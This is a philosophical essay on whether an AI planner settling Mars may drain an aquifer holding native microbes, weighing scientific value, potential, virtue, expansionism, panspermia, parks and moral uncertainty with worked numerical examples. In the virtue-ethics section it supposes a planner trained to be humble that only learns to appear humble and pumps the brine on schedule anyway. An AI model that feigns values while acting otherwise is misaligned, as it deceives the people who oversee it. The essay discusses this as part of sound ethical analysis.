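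So a record can't fully replace a living biosphere, even for scientists. The living biosphere always keeps some scientific value, but that value may be small. Biologists have studied *E. coli* since the 1880s and are still learning from it, so the important questions about an alien microbe could last for a very long time. Once only a few were left, though, it would be hard to deny a town its water for the sake of answering them. Schwartz suggests keeping representative ecosystems on parts of a planet, provided that the native life can survive there. If the same community lived safely in another aquifer, science would lose little when the settlers used this one.

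An AI planner could also finish the research sooner. If it worked ten times as fast as human biologists, it might answer 50 years' worth of questions in five, except those limited by how fast the cells grow. It probably should not decide when the research is finished, because it also has a use for the water.

In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb questions how long Mars would be protected under the argument in Stoner's *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (2017). If protection ends when the research does, settlers might lose nothing, because scientists could do much of the research while engineers were still preparing the settlement. Gottlieb therefore takes Stoner to mean that the protection is permanent, and compares Mars to the Great Pyramids, which people may not turn into hotels even if archaeologists have little left to learn.

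The comparison is a good one, but the objection to the hotels now has more to do with history and what the pyramids mean to people than with science. Stoner's principle, as Gottlieb quotes it, covers "scientific or non-scientific values", so it can still apply after the research is done, but only if the aquifer has non-scientific value.

### What the microbes might become

Cockell treats microbes' potential to evolve into complex life as part of their intrinsic value. Even a sentientist, who thinks only beings that can feel matter morally, could want to protect microbes for this potential, because any descendants that could feel would matter once they existed.

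The usual objection is that the potential to gain a moral status doesn't confer that status now. A medical student may become a surgeon, but that doesn't entitle her to operate today. Smith gives potential some weight, but limits it for two reasons. Over a long enough time, the bacteria in his bathroom have as much potential as those on Mars. And leaving Mars to its microbes could require existing people to give up a great deal for the sake of beings who may never exist.

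His first reason is weaker, because draining the only inhabited aquifer on Mars would end a whole line of evolution, while cleaning a bathroom doesn't. The second is stronger, particularly because intelligent Martians seem so unlikely. On Earth, microbes took roughly three billion years to evolve into animals, with the help of sunlit oceans and later plenty of oxygen. The aquifer has neither. Smith would still consider potential when choosing between two microbial species, for instance if the settlers had to use one of two inhabited aquifers.

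If potential matters, the planner may also have a reason to increase it. McKay, for example, would restore Mars's earlier, warmer climate for the benefit of any native life. Stoner considers this the most plausible argument for changing Mars, although the restored planet might still be uninhabitable for humans.

Potential can even count against the microbes. Schwartz imagines an asteroid heading for Earth that would kill every human and most other life. New forms of life might evolve afterwards, as mammals flourished after the dinosaurs died out, but few people would let the asteroid hit for that reason. The settlers also have potential, and they are much more likely to realise it. Anyone who argues from potential therefore has to explain why the microbes' possible descendants should count for more than the settlers' probable ones.

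Even if the argument from potential works, it gives a reason to protect the microbes' line of descent rather than the place where they live. A planner that moved a healthy population to another aquifer could claim to have moved its potential too.

### What kind of person would do it

In Nautilus' *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars* (2017), the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses *virtue ethics*, which judges actions by the character they display. He thinks terraforming Mars would display two vices, insensitivity to beauty and *hubris*, or excessive pride. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* recounts his example of a hiker who smashes some beautiful icicles. The hiker shows insensitivity to beauty, even though the icicles would soon have melted and perhaps nobody else would have seen them.

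Sparrow designed the argument for a lifeless Mars because he thinks even bacteria would give people a more direct reason to hold back. The aquifer has little beauty to overlook, so the charge of hubris is more convincing there. Pumping out the brine before anyone understood what was living in it would be arrogant.

Sparrow wants to avoid relying on mysterious values in nature, but Schwartz objects that failing to see beauty on Mars is a vice only if the beauty is really there. Sparrow has also argued that Mars is not humanity's proper place because people need spacesuits to visit it. Schwartz replies that people would die without protective clothing in many parts of the Earth too. In response to the danger of a disastrous failure, Schwartz cites the view that a failed attempt to warm Mars would leave it much as it is now. That is reassuring only if the planet is lifeless, because any native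 microbes killed by the attempt would not come back.

Stoner's 2017 paper objects, more practically, that Sparrow relies on a version of virtue ethics that hardly anyone accepts, in which an act is wrong because of the character it shows. Stoner's later survey keeps the charge of arrogance but drops the theory. He recalls that settlers in North America tried to eradicate wolves without understanding the ecosystems that depended on them, and he sees the same attitude in Elon Musk's description of Mars as "a fixer-upper of a planet". This version is more persuasive, since people can regret what happened to the wolves whatever moral theory they hold.

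Stoner concedes that the argument from character would not rule out terraforming by people who learned and preserved as much as they could and went ahead with regret. Sparrow agrees that settling other worlds is not necessarily wrong, and that much depends on the spirit in which people do it. The argument therefore forbids destroying the microbes carelessly but may allow it when done with care.

In *Ethics in Extraterrestrial Humanity*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Kojima (2025) argues that virtue ethics is the best approach to alien life because nobody knows what such life will be like. Kojima also argues that theories based on duties or consequences have so far relied on too many assumptions from Earth. Virtue ethics helps at the start, since a humble explorer would stop the drill without first needing proof that the cells can feel, but it helps less once the cells are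 understood, because two humble people who knew everything about them could still disagree about whether to pump.

With an AI planner, it is also unclear whose character is in question. Kojima asks whether a superintelligence could act on virtue ethics at all. If the planner has no character, any vice belongs to the people who sent it to drill without telling it what to do about living things. If it has one, its designers could try to train it to be humble, but it might learn only to appear humble. Such a system could study the cells for ten years, write a tribute to them and still pump the brine on schedule. The designers could test for this in simulations by checking whether it ever accepts a worse site to spare something alive.

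## Why settle space, and whether spreading life justifies replacing it

How badly the settlers need the aquifer depends on why anyone wants them on Mars. *Expansionist values* call for using or filling ever more of space, as an end or as a means. Their defenders mostly give one of three reasons: a second home would insure humanity against disaster, a bigger civilisation would contain more good lives, or life itself ought to spread. A planner's treatment of the microbes would depend heavily on which reason it followed.

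### A second home

Survival seems to be the most popular reason for settling space. It ranked above new energy resources in an online poll by the Space Settlement Institute, cited in *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (Makukov and shCherbak, 2014). The danger may well be serious. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives humanity a 1 in 6 chance of not surviving the next century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gives civilisation even odds of getting through the current century without a global collapse. These are informed guesses, and a collapse would not necessarily mean extinction.

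Each new settlement adds less protection than the one before. If every world has a 1 in 10 chance of losing all its people over some period, and the disasters are independent, the chance of extinction is 10% with one world, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. The second world removes nine percentage points of risk, and the third removes less than one. Some dangers, such as a war or a hostile AI, could also reach every world at once. If those had a 5% chance of killing everyone, no number of settlements would bring the total risk below 5%.

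A planner that wanted only reasonable insurance would value the aquifer only as a way of keeping one settlement alive. Suppose a town over the aquifer had a 90% chance of surviving without supply ships, and a town over buried ice had an 80% chance. If the planner built two independent towns over ice, the chance that at least one survived would be 96%. The two towns would cost more, but they would provide better insurance than one town over the aquifer and leave the microbes alone.

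### More good lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom cares about how many people a settled universe could hold. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimates that very advanced technology could use the resources around one star to run 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>. The number of simulated people who could live at once is then:

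10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> fewer per second. Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can use his lower figure, which assumes ten billion biological humans per star. Each second of delay then still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

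Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor the greatest possible hurry. Extinction would lose the whole settled future, not just the years lost to a delay. If a settled universe would last a billion years, waiting 10 million years would lose 1% of it, which is about as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of never settling it at all. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so even a tiny gain in safety would outweigh it.

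Bostrom aims the argument at utilitarians, who want to bring about the greatest total well-being, though he thinks it works for any view that adds up good lives without counting later ones for much less. It also depends on the claim that failing to create a happy person is a loss, which many people doubt because nobody exists to suffer it. Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism for them, on which we have duties mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this version, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to world poverty or disease, unless some of those people could live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. If they could, speed would matter to them as well as safety.

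Bostrom does not discuss alien microbes, and they would add nothing to his total, because they have no experiences that could make their lives worthwhile. But simulated people need matter and energy rather than a habitable planet, so a civilisation could leave a great many inhabited planets alone and still simulate nearly all of his 10<sup>38</sup> lives. Even on the biological figure, sparing an entire star system reduces the total by only one part in ten trillion. That is still room for ten billion people, however, and a planner told to maximise the total would not give it up.

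### More life

The chemist Michael Mautner wants more living matter of any kind. In *panbiotic ethics*, his name for the view, people should spread life to every place that could support it. Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, argues roughly as follows:

1. All organisms behave as if survival and reproduction were their purpose.
2. If something behaves in every observable way as if it had a purpose, then in effect it has that purpose.
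3. Humans are organisms.
4. Therefore humans have the purpose of protecting and spreading life.

Peters's objection to other attempts to derive values from nature can also be made against premise 2, since a tendency to do something is not a reason to do it. The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Organisms spread their own descendants, not life in general, and many bacteria make poisons that kill their neighbours.

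Mautner proposes measuring success in kilogram-years, the mass of living matter multiplied by the time it exists. He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms of life. Over the Sun's remaining five billion years, that comes to 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilogram-years. He notes that turning all matter into living things and making them last would give the highest possible total.

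This measure can easily favour replacing native microbes. Suppose that the cells in the aquifer weigh 1,000 tonnes altogether, and that their water could support 100,000 tonnes of crops, trees and people. The cells contribute a million kilogram-years each year and the settlement would contribute a hundred million, so a planner maximising the total would pump out the water for the settlement. The cells might not even count, because Mautner defines the life he values by its cycle of genes and proteins, and says that his ethics concerns "our own family" of such life first. Life from a second genesis, which McKay most wants to protect, might have no genes or proteins and so could be worth nothing on Mautner's scale.

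Mautner would not welcome this result, because he also says that destroying life is evil. To reduce the risk to native organisms, he would send microbes to young solar systems where life has probably not begun. If the microbes met local life anyway, he suggests, the two might merge into a new biology, and "life will benefit" either way. This is too optimistic, because two unrelated biologies probably could not exchange genes. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* lists a more likely outcome, in which Earth microbes take the resources and the natives starve. Mautner would also object to leaving the aquifer to an AI, because he insists that control must stay with biological brains, which have a stake in the survival of biological life.

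Randolph and McKay also want life to expand, but they want richness and diversity rather than mass. That goal protects the aquifer better if the planner counts diversity across the universe, not just on Mars. If 5,000 species from Earth replaced 50 native ones, Mars would have a hundred times as many species, but the universe would lose 50 and gain none, because the new arrivals already live on Earth. Evolution on Mars might produce new species over millions of years, but they would all be branches of Earth's existing family tree.

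Their reply to Kelly Smith makes the same point about a dog. Smith imagines himself in a lifeboat with his son and his dog Cleo, without enough water for all of them, and says that Cleo must go overboard because she has no intrinsic value. Randolph and McKay agree that she must go, but only as a last resort. They add that her death would not reduce the diversity of life, since there are plenty of other dogs. The invented case differs because no one in it knows of any other Martians.

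### Seeding other planets

*Directed panspermia* means deliberately sending microbes to other planets to start life there. The idea began as a theory about the past. In the twentieth century Carl Sagan, and later Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel, considered whether an earlier civilisation had seeded the Earth. Sivula sets out the case for doing it in the future:

1. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last far longer in other solar systems.
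2. It is better for life to exist than not.
3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. A catastrophe could wipe out humanity, the only species on Earth able to spread life.
5. Therefore people have a duty to spread life to other solar systems, unless something outweighs it.

He supports premise 2 with a thought experiment. The last person alive knows that all life on Earth will die painlessly after her unless she makes a fair amount of effort to save some of it. She decides not to bother. Most people think she acts wrongly, although no human being is worse off.

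The argument is strongest for lifeless planets. If a probe found native microbes at its destination, they would be evidence against premise 3, as a second genesis on Mars would be, and so would weaken the case for replacing them. To justify replacement, someone would have to argue that microbes are common and only complex life is rare and valuable.

The physicist Claudius Gros makes a similar argument in *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), which proposes the Genesis project. On Earth, bacteria took about a billion years to develop fully, and complex cells took about another billion. Many planets probably stay habitable for one or two billion years at most, so any life there would not have time to produce plants or animals. Sending microbes from Earth would give evolution on such a planet a head start of three to four billion years.

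Lasers would push a small robotic craft to a modest speed, and its journey would take thousands of years. It would brake with a magnetic sail, a huge superconducting loop that pushes against the thin gas between the stars. The craft would then examine the planet from orbit, build suitable microbes in an on-board gene laboratory from a database of genomes, and drop them onto the planet in tiny capsules, perhaps over several centuries. Gros expects up to a few dozen suitable planets within 100 light years.

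He excludes planets with multicellular life, because Earth microbes might kill creatures whose immune systems could not recognise them. He finds planets with only microbes harder to decide. He accepts that independent life may be valuable in itself, but says that the Genesis project rests on the same belief. The decision then requires weighing the native microbes, which may not have time to evolve into complex life, against Earth microbes that might evolve into it.

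Gros revised parts of the plan three years later in *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019), which argues more openly for replacing simple life but also gives the mission a stricter rule for turning back.

| | 2016 paper | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Planets that stay habitable too briefly for complex life to evolve | Planets of small red stars, if early oxygen kept life from starting there |
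| Why science does not protect the natives | The planets are too far away for detailed study | By the time a probe arrived, science would have little left to learn there |
| Replacing native microbes | Possibly justified, after comparing their prospects with those of Earth microbes | Apparently right, especially if the galaxy has many planets with simple life |
| When the mission aborts | If it sees higher life from orbit | If it detects any life from orbit |

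The 2019 paper is a little odd in that it defends replacing microbes but has the probe leave if it finds them. In practice, the native life most at risk would be whatever the probe failed to detect. Gros acknowledges this problem, citing Mars as a world where sparse life would be hard to rule out, and calls for protocols on how sure a mission must be that there is none. The cells in the aquifer live underground, where an orbiter would probably miss them, so they would trigger neither of his abort rules.

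The 2016 paper leaves the final decision to the AI on board. Telescopes on Earth cannot prove that a planet is uninhabited, and the probe could get instructions only if someone were still listening thousands of years after the launch. Gros admits that this may seem imprudent but expects it to look less so within a few decades. Besides detecting any life, the AI would have to weigh the competing values, and Gros does not say how much an independent origin of life should count against a better chance of producing animals.

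His own figures make that chance look small. Animals need oxygen, and Gros thinks most habitable planets would take a few billion years to build up an oxygen-rich atmosphere, if they ever did. A planet with one or two billion years left would become uninhabitable first. He hopes to find exceptions where oxygen could accumulate in 10 to 100 million years. On most planets, however, the mission would simply have replaced native microbes with microbes from Earth. (The oxygen planets of the 2019 paper would avoid this problem, and they might have no natives to replace.)

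Gros also compares the native life to the bacteria that people kill when they brush their teeth, and suggests that seeding a few planets would leave simple life undisturbed on perhaps billions of others. The toothbrush comparison fails, as Milligan's parallel case did, because brushing your teeth does not end a biosphere. The appeal to billions of other planets is better, but if life began separately on each of them, every replacement would still destroy something that exists nowhere else. The argument also applies equally well to each further planet, so an AI that launched enough probes could use it until few such planets remained.

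Even if Gros is right, his argument does not support the settlers' case. Destroying the Martian cells to supply a town with water would end one line of evolution without starting another. Gros also says that the Genesis project is not for human benefit and works far too slowly to prepare a planet for people. He accepts that science is a good reason to protect life within the solar system, where probes arrive in years rather than millennia.

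### Suffering on seeded worlds

If a seeding mission succeeded, it might eventually produce animals that suffer. O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that this makes the value of such a mission negative:

1. There is a huge amount of suffering among wild animals on Earth.
2. General features of natural selection explain why.
3. Natural selection would work in the same way on a seeded planet.
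4. Therefore suffering would probably prevail there too.

Sivula explains premise 2 by pointing out that many species produce far more young than can survive. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season, and if the population is stable, on average only about two of a female's offspring live to replace their parents. Most of the rest starve or are eaten. Many die before they can feel anything, but so many hatch that bad lives may still outnumber good ones among those that can feel. Scientists and philosophers still dispute this, partly because nobody knows how to compare a tadpole's pain with a frog's contentment.

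O'Brien also argues that people who create sentient beings owe them something, as parents do, and that nobody could look after animals that evolved light years away and a billion years later. This argument does not depend on adding up pleasure and pain.

Sivula finds the risk of suffering harder to address than the risk to native life, because better sensors and a careful choice of planets would not remove it. He concludes that people should not seed planets until they know more. In *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) weigh the biocentric case for spreading life against the danger of astronomical suffering and, according to *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, also oppose seeding for now. In a shorter piece, *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg warns that people cannot wait too long either.

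Brian Tomasik raises the same worry about terraforming, so it would apply to a settlement that filled Mars with wild animals but not to a sealed town with vegetable gardens. Someone convinced that evolution produces more misery than happiness would also have no reason to spare native microbes that might one day evolve into animals, and might even prefer a sterile planet. This reasoning probably doesn't count against the cells in the aquifer, since animals seem so unlikely to evolve there.

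### The case against the empire

The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced civilisations will want to expand much at all. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays compact and uses its resources ever more efficiently. He has several reasons for favouring the city-state:

- Humans expand because natural selection favoured ancestors who had many children and filled new territory. Minds that run on computers would not inherit these drives.
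- Travel between stars will probably never be cheap. By his reading of history, even the colonial empires on Earth cost more than they gained.
- An empire needs large military and colonial forces, which a tyrant could turn on its own citizens.
- Astronomers have seen no sign of a civilisation that spans a galaxy.

He admits that the last point is weak evidence, because there may be nobody else out there. He also answers the claim that dying stars will eventually force everyone to move. Stars turn less than 1% of their mass into usable energy, and a civilisation could get at least ten times as much from the gravity of the dense remnant a star leaves behind.

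Ćirković thinks that colonising an inhabited world would almost certainly mean replacing its ecosystems. He says this might be justifiable if survival required it, but that survival never will as long as a civilisation can live as a city-state, so in his view the city-state model removes the moral problem. It does for life around other stars, but his city-state uses the resources of its own planetary system, which in our case includes Mars. A highly efficient civilisation that never left the solar system could still drain the aquifer on Mars.

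### Will expansionists win anyway?

Even if most civilisations lost interest in expansion, the few that kept it might end up with nearly everything. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay that builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, puts the argument like this:

1. Some values encourage expansion more than others.
2. Other things being equal, agents with those values will take more territory.
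3. Therefore they will come to hold most of settled space.

Small differences in how fast settlers expand could add up. Imagine two groups that start with one world each. The first doesn't search for life before it builds, and it doubles its settlements every 100 years. The second searches every world first, so it takes 110 years to double. After 2,200 years the first group has doubled 22 times and the second 20 times, so the first has four times as many settlements.

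The essay predicts that competition within a civilisation will matter much more than competition between civilisations, unless something fixes a civilisation's values early. It also describes a strong counter-argument, that agents who want happy lives, or almost anything else, could see that they were in a race, expand as fast as possible and pursue their real aims later. An observer could then learn little about the winners' values from their expansion. A reader of the essay adds that strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time, a condition not yet met on Earth. Another reader points out that if all ships travelled at close to the speed of light, keen and reluctant expansionists would spread at nearly the same rate.

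The argument predicts who will hold most of space but doesn't show that they should. Weeds spread faster than orchids, but that doesn't make them better. The argument also has little bearing on a single AI system that people have designed. Organisms want to reproduce because those that didn't left no descendants, but engineers can build a planner without that drive. If all its copies keep the same values and do not compete, selection can't favor some copies over others.

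Selection would return if the copies could change their values, or if rival agencies used different planners. If each agency hired whichever planner finished its last settlement soonest, a planner that stopped to search for microbes would lose contracts to one that did not. After a few rounds, the careless planner would build most of the settlements, even if nobody valued expansion for its own sake. If every agency required the same search for life before construction, the careful planner would no longer be at a disadvantage.

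## How to weigh a biosphere against a settlement

If every agency required the same search for life before construction, the agencies would still have to agree on what a planner should do when the search found some. At the aquifer, the settlers want the water, the biologists want time, and some people want the cells left alone for good. A planner could turn these claims into a decision in at least four ways:

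- use a fixed exchange rate, which prices a biosphere in human lives or some other common unit
- give one value absolute priority, and use the others only to break ties
- follow a *side constraint*, a limit on permitted actions that it doesn't trade against benefits, with a threshold at which the limit gives way
- divide the territory, closing some places to settlers and opening the rest.

### Conflicts over the same place

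Planetary protection can even conflict with the science it serves. Persson (2018), in *A Philosophical Outlook on Potential Conflicts*, points out that nobody can sterilise a spacecraft completely, so the only way to rule out contamination is not to launch.

Commerce makes the conflict worse. Persson observes that the pursuit of knowledge usually gives way when it conflicts with making money. The microbes might have commercial value, since a company could copy their resistance to radiation into Earth bacteria or charge tourists to see them. The company would then want the cells alive, as the biologists do. But it might need them for much less time than the biologists would, and the tourists would bring microbes from Earth. If something else in the same place were worth more, as the water probably would be, the company would have little reason to spare the native ones.

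Persson sets out five possible conclusions about alien life:

1. It is valuable only as something to study.
2. It has some other value, but the present rules already protect that.
3. Its value limits what researchers may do to it once they find it.
4. Its value calls for protection with no end date.
5. Its value trumps everything else, so people must stop doing anything that might interfere with it.

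He leaves the choice open but leans towards the fourth, and suggests a separate environmental treaty for other planets. A planner that accepted the fourth conclusion would know how long to protect the aquifer, but not how much the settlers should give up for it.

### A fixed exchange rate

Designers could tell the planner that ending a biosphere is as bad as the deaths of ten billion people. The planner could then multiply to weigh small risks, so a 1% chance of ending the biosphere would count as 100 million deaths. With the risk weighted that heavily, it would switch to the second-best site at once.

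The loss of the aquifer's biosphere looks small once the planner counts future people. On the lower of Bostrom's two estimates, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means more than ten trillion fewer lives. A planner that thought using the aquifer would speed up settlement by a thousandth of a second would therefore drain it. This is often called *swamping*, where one consideration is given numbers so large that nothing else affects the result.

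Valuing a biosphere more highly doesn't solve the problem. On the same estimate, a biosphere would have to be worth more than 10<sup>23</sup> lives to outweigh a century's delay, and at that rate the planner should let everyone on Earth die to save one aquifer. No single rate of lives per biosphere gives sensible answers for both a town and a supercluster. The designers could tell the planner to count only the people a decision affects fairly directly. That would help a good deal, but the instruction would then matter more than the rate.

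### Should the price fall as more life turns up?

A fixed rate also gives the thousandth inhabited world the same value as the first. Persson thinks the first alien life people find will have extra value because it is the first and, until people find more, unique. He adds that life on different worlds will probably differ so much that each example will still be unique in some way. That suggests a value that drops after the first discovery but never gets close to zero.

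It would be risky to let the penalty for ending a biosphere keep falling as more biospheres are found. Suppose the penalty is 1,000/*n* points when *n* biospheres are known. Usefully, it rises again as biospheres disappear, reaching the full 1,000 for the last one. But imagine a thousand inhabited worlds, each with its own planner, too far apart to consult each other. Each planner counts the loss of its own biosphere as a single point, so if they all go ahead, they count 1,000 points of damage between them. By the same formula, the whole collection was worth 1,000 + 500 + 333 and so on, or about 7,500 points.

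Every planner applied the formula correctly, but together they destroyed all known alien life in exchange for about an eighth of its value. Copies of one AI system would be especially likely to do this, since they would all reason the same way. The designers could prevent it by deciding in advance how many biospheres the planners may use in total, or by giving each biosphere a minimum value that doesn't depend on the others.

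### Absolute priority

If a value always comes first, no amount of any other value can outweigh it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning method that can rank moral theories in this way, so that any gain on a higher-ranked theory comes before every gain on a lower one. In its main example, stealing some insulin is better on a utilitarian view, and waiting is better on an absolutist view. No plan is best on both, so the choice depends on which theory is ranked higher.

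A planner that ranked the survival of native cells above everything else would ignore Bostrom's numbers, but it could do almost nothing. Any well or rocket exhaust might kill a cell, so a single native cell would block the settlement. If the rule covered all microbes, it would even forbid sterilising the spacecraft, a point Persson makes about biocentrism.

A planner that ranks the biosphere first, instead of the cell, can kill individual microbes, but it must still choose the plan with the lowest risk to the biosphere, however small the difference. If one plan has a 1 in a billion chance of ending the biosphere and another has a 1 in two billion chance, the planner must choose the second, even if the settlers would starve under it. In practice no two plans carry exactly the same risk, so the planner would never get as far as considering the settlers.

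Ranking people first is no better. The planner would then wipe out a biosphere to improve the settlers' chances by one in a billion.

### A constraint that can give way

The limit in COSPAR's proposed new route for Mars missions, which Cowing reported in September, is a side constraint. It rules out any mission with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the planet, whatever the benefit, and requires no further justification for missions below that figure. A similar rule for the aquifer might forbid any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending a native ecosystem, unless at least 100 people would otherwise die.

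This seems closer to how people ordinarily think about serious harms. The planner could dig, build and even kill some microbes without calculating the worth of each one, but it couldn't cross the limit just to build a town more cheaply or quickly. Nobody's life depends on the aquifer yet, so the planner would have to build elsewhere or not at all.

The second number is effectively an exchange rate for emergencies, since it treats an ecosystem as worth 100 lives. The planner must let 99 people die to protect the ecosystem but must sacrifice it to save 100. If "people" includes everyone who might ever be born, nearly any delay would count as an emergency and the constraint would hardly ever apply.

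The planner may also have caused the emergency, like the traveller who went to pet a polar bear. The designers could say the exception doesn't cover emergencies the planner should have foreseen. But then a hundred settlers might die because of a machine's bad planning, and it is hard to believe anyone on Earth would enforce the rule.

### Planetary parks

Dividing the territory avoids some of these calculations. Cockell and Horneck (2004), in *A Planetary Park system for Mars*, suggested locations for the first seven parks. Two years later, Cockell and Horneck (2006), in *Planetary parks*, argued that parks should protect representative regions of other worlds, for their intrinsic value as well as their usefulness, while companies could develop the land outside. CBS News' *"Planetary parks" could protect space wilderness* (2013) lists the rules they had in mind for Mars:

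- Nobody may leave waste or spacecraft parts in a park.
- Uncrewed spacecraft may not land there.
- People may enter on foot or by surface vehicle along set routes, or land by rocket in set areas.
- The outsides of all suits, vehicles and machines must be sterile.

One advantage of a park is that people can support it for different reasons. As *Planetary parks twenty years on* (2024) explains, a single system can protect one place for science, another for its beauty and a third for its historical artefacts. A biocentrist and a geologist could both vote for a park covering the aquifer. Settlers could accept it too, if they got firm rights to the land outside.

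Antarctica offers a precedent. *Environmental Ethics for Astrobiological Exploration* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the summary of a talk about the lakes beneath the Antarctic ice, which are dark, isolated and a fair stand-in for the aquifer. The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol requires states to protect the intrinsic value of the environment as well as its scientific value. States can therefore agree to such language, which weakens the worry that an ethical aim would prevent any agreement in space. Researchers have also written a code of conduct for sampling the lakes. At one borehole, 1,087 metres deep, a ring of ultraviolet light decontaminated equipment on its way in. Careful drilling was compatible with protection there, but nobody wanted to use the water to supply a settlement.

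Parks are hard to protect because life and water can cross their boundaries. Cockell and Horneck admit that dust storms can carry microbes across the whole planet. None of the listed rules would stop the settlers from sinking a well just outside the park and draining the aquifer beneath it. Every hole the planner drilled to find the aquifer's edge would also risk contaminating it. In slides published by UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office, a speaker called this kind of problem the environmentalist's paradox: protecting a place requires understanding it, which requires exploring it, which damages it.

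Changes to the atmosphere would affect every park on Mars, so parks would also need a rule for the whole planet. Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues (2026), in *What We Could Lose by Trying to Make Mars Habitable*, compare the planet's rock, ice and atmosphere to a library that scientists have only begun to read, and warn that terraforming could erase it. Lindquist (2022) argues in a doctoral dissertation that all of Mars counts as wilderness. He proposes more parks, with criteria for drawing their borders, and holds that terraforming is wrong unless there are strong enough reasons for it.

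Any division also has to specify how much can be used. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes using at most one eighth of the solar system. If the space economy grew at 3.5% a year, it would reach that limit after about 400 years. An economy growing at that rate doubles every 20 years, so three more doublings would take it from an eighth to the whole solar system in only 60 years. The paper therefore recommends agreeing on the limit now, before anyone has an interest in breaking it.

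An eighth of the total area could still contain every inhabited aquifer, because settlers and native life both need water. The limit would have to apply separately to each kind of place. If planners could use at most one in eight inhabited aquifers, they could use none until they had found eight, and then only one. This quota would also deal with the thousand planners if someone assigned the openings centrally. It would not help settlers who have found only one aquifer and have nowhere else to go.

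### When nobody knows which view is right

To apply any of these rules, someone has to decide how much the cells matter, and the arguments about microbes haven't produced agreement. A designer might face what philosophers call *moral uncertainty*, being 95% confident that microbes don't matter in themselves but thinking there is a 5% chance that ending their biosphere would be a terrible wrong.

The simplest response is to act on whichever view seems most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this ignores how much is at stake. They imagine that Susan thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to matter a lot or not at all. Two of her three options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, although she is certain that it isn't the best.

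They recommend maximising *expected choiceworthiness* for moral views that can be put on one scale. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours it, and a person's *credence* in a view is how likely they think it is to be true. The planner multiplies each view's score for an option by the planner's credence in that view, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

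This is how people are supposed to deal with uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it would be arbitrary to treat moral uncertainty differently. In their example, Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about chickens' minds or about what makes something a person, and it would be bizarre if she had to find out before deciding what to eat. A planner could easily have the same doubt about an unfamiliar cell.

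In an invented example at the aquifer, microbes don't matter in themselves under View A, but destroying their biosphere is a grave wrong under View B.

| Option | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| Build over the aquifer | +100 | −1,000 |
| Build at the other site | +90 | +90 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |

If the planner has a 5% credence in View B, building over the aquifer scores 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. The other site scores 90 under either view, so the planner builds there, even though it is 95% confident that the aquifer site would be better.

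More generally, if *p* is the credence in View B, the aquifer scores 100 − 1,100*p*. That falls below 90 once *p* passes about 0.9%. If there is no other site, the planner compares the aquifer with not building, and View B wins only when *p* passes about 9.1%. The credence needed depends heavily on how good the other site is:

| Score of the other site on both views | Credence in View B needed to spare the aquifer |
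|---|---|
| 99 | 0.09% |
| 90 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 4.5% |
| No other site | 9.1% |

So most of the microbes' protection comes from having another site that is almost as good. Engineers who improved ice mining enough to raise that site from 90 to 99 would cut the required credence by a factor of ten, and it is hard to imagine a philosophical argument that would help the microbes as much. The planner must also search for other sites. If it stopped when it found a good one, it would make the microbes' position much worse, even without judging their value.

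### Raising the stakes

Now suppose the settlement is meant to secure humanity's long-term future. The aquifer site scores 1,000,000 on View A, the other site scores 900,000 on both views, and View B still gives −1,000 for building over the aquifer. The planner now chooses the other site only if its credence in View B is above about 10%. Without another site, that credence would have to pass about 99.9% to stop the planner, so it would drain the aquifer even if it were 99% sure that this was a grave wrong.

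The other site is still 10% worse than the aquifer, but that 10% is now 100,000 points. If the gap had stayed at 10 points, a credence of 0.001% in View B would be enough to favor the other site. A large future therefore doesn't always outweigh the microbes. It does when the planner thinks a slightly worse site would lose a fixed share of that future. There is usually little reason to think so, because humanity's survival for a billion years probably doesn't depend on whether one town gets its water from brine or melted ice.

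Even the 10% figure favors the microbes, because it is based on the assumption that, under View B, the town counts for nothing if it destroys the life below. Someone who held View B might instead count the town in full and subtract 1,100 points for the microbes. The total is still −1,000 in the original example. In the new one it is 998,900, which is more than the other site's 900,000, so the planner would drain the aquifer even if it were certain of View B.

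### Do the scores share a scale?

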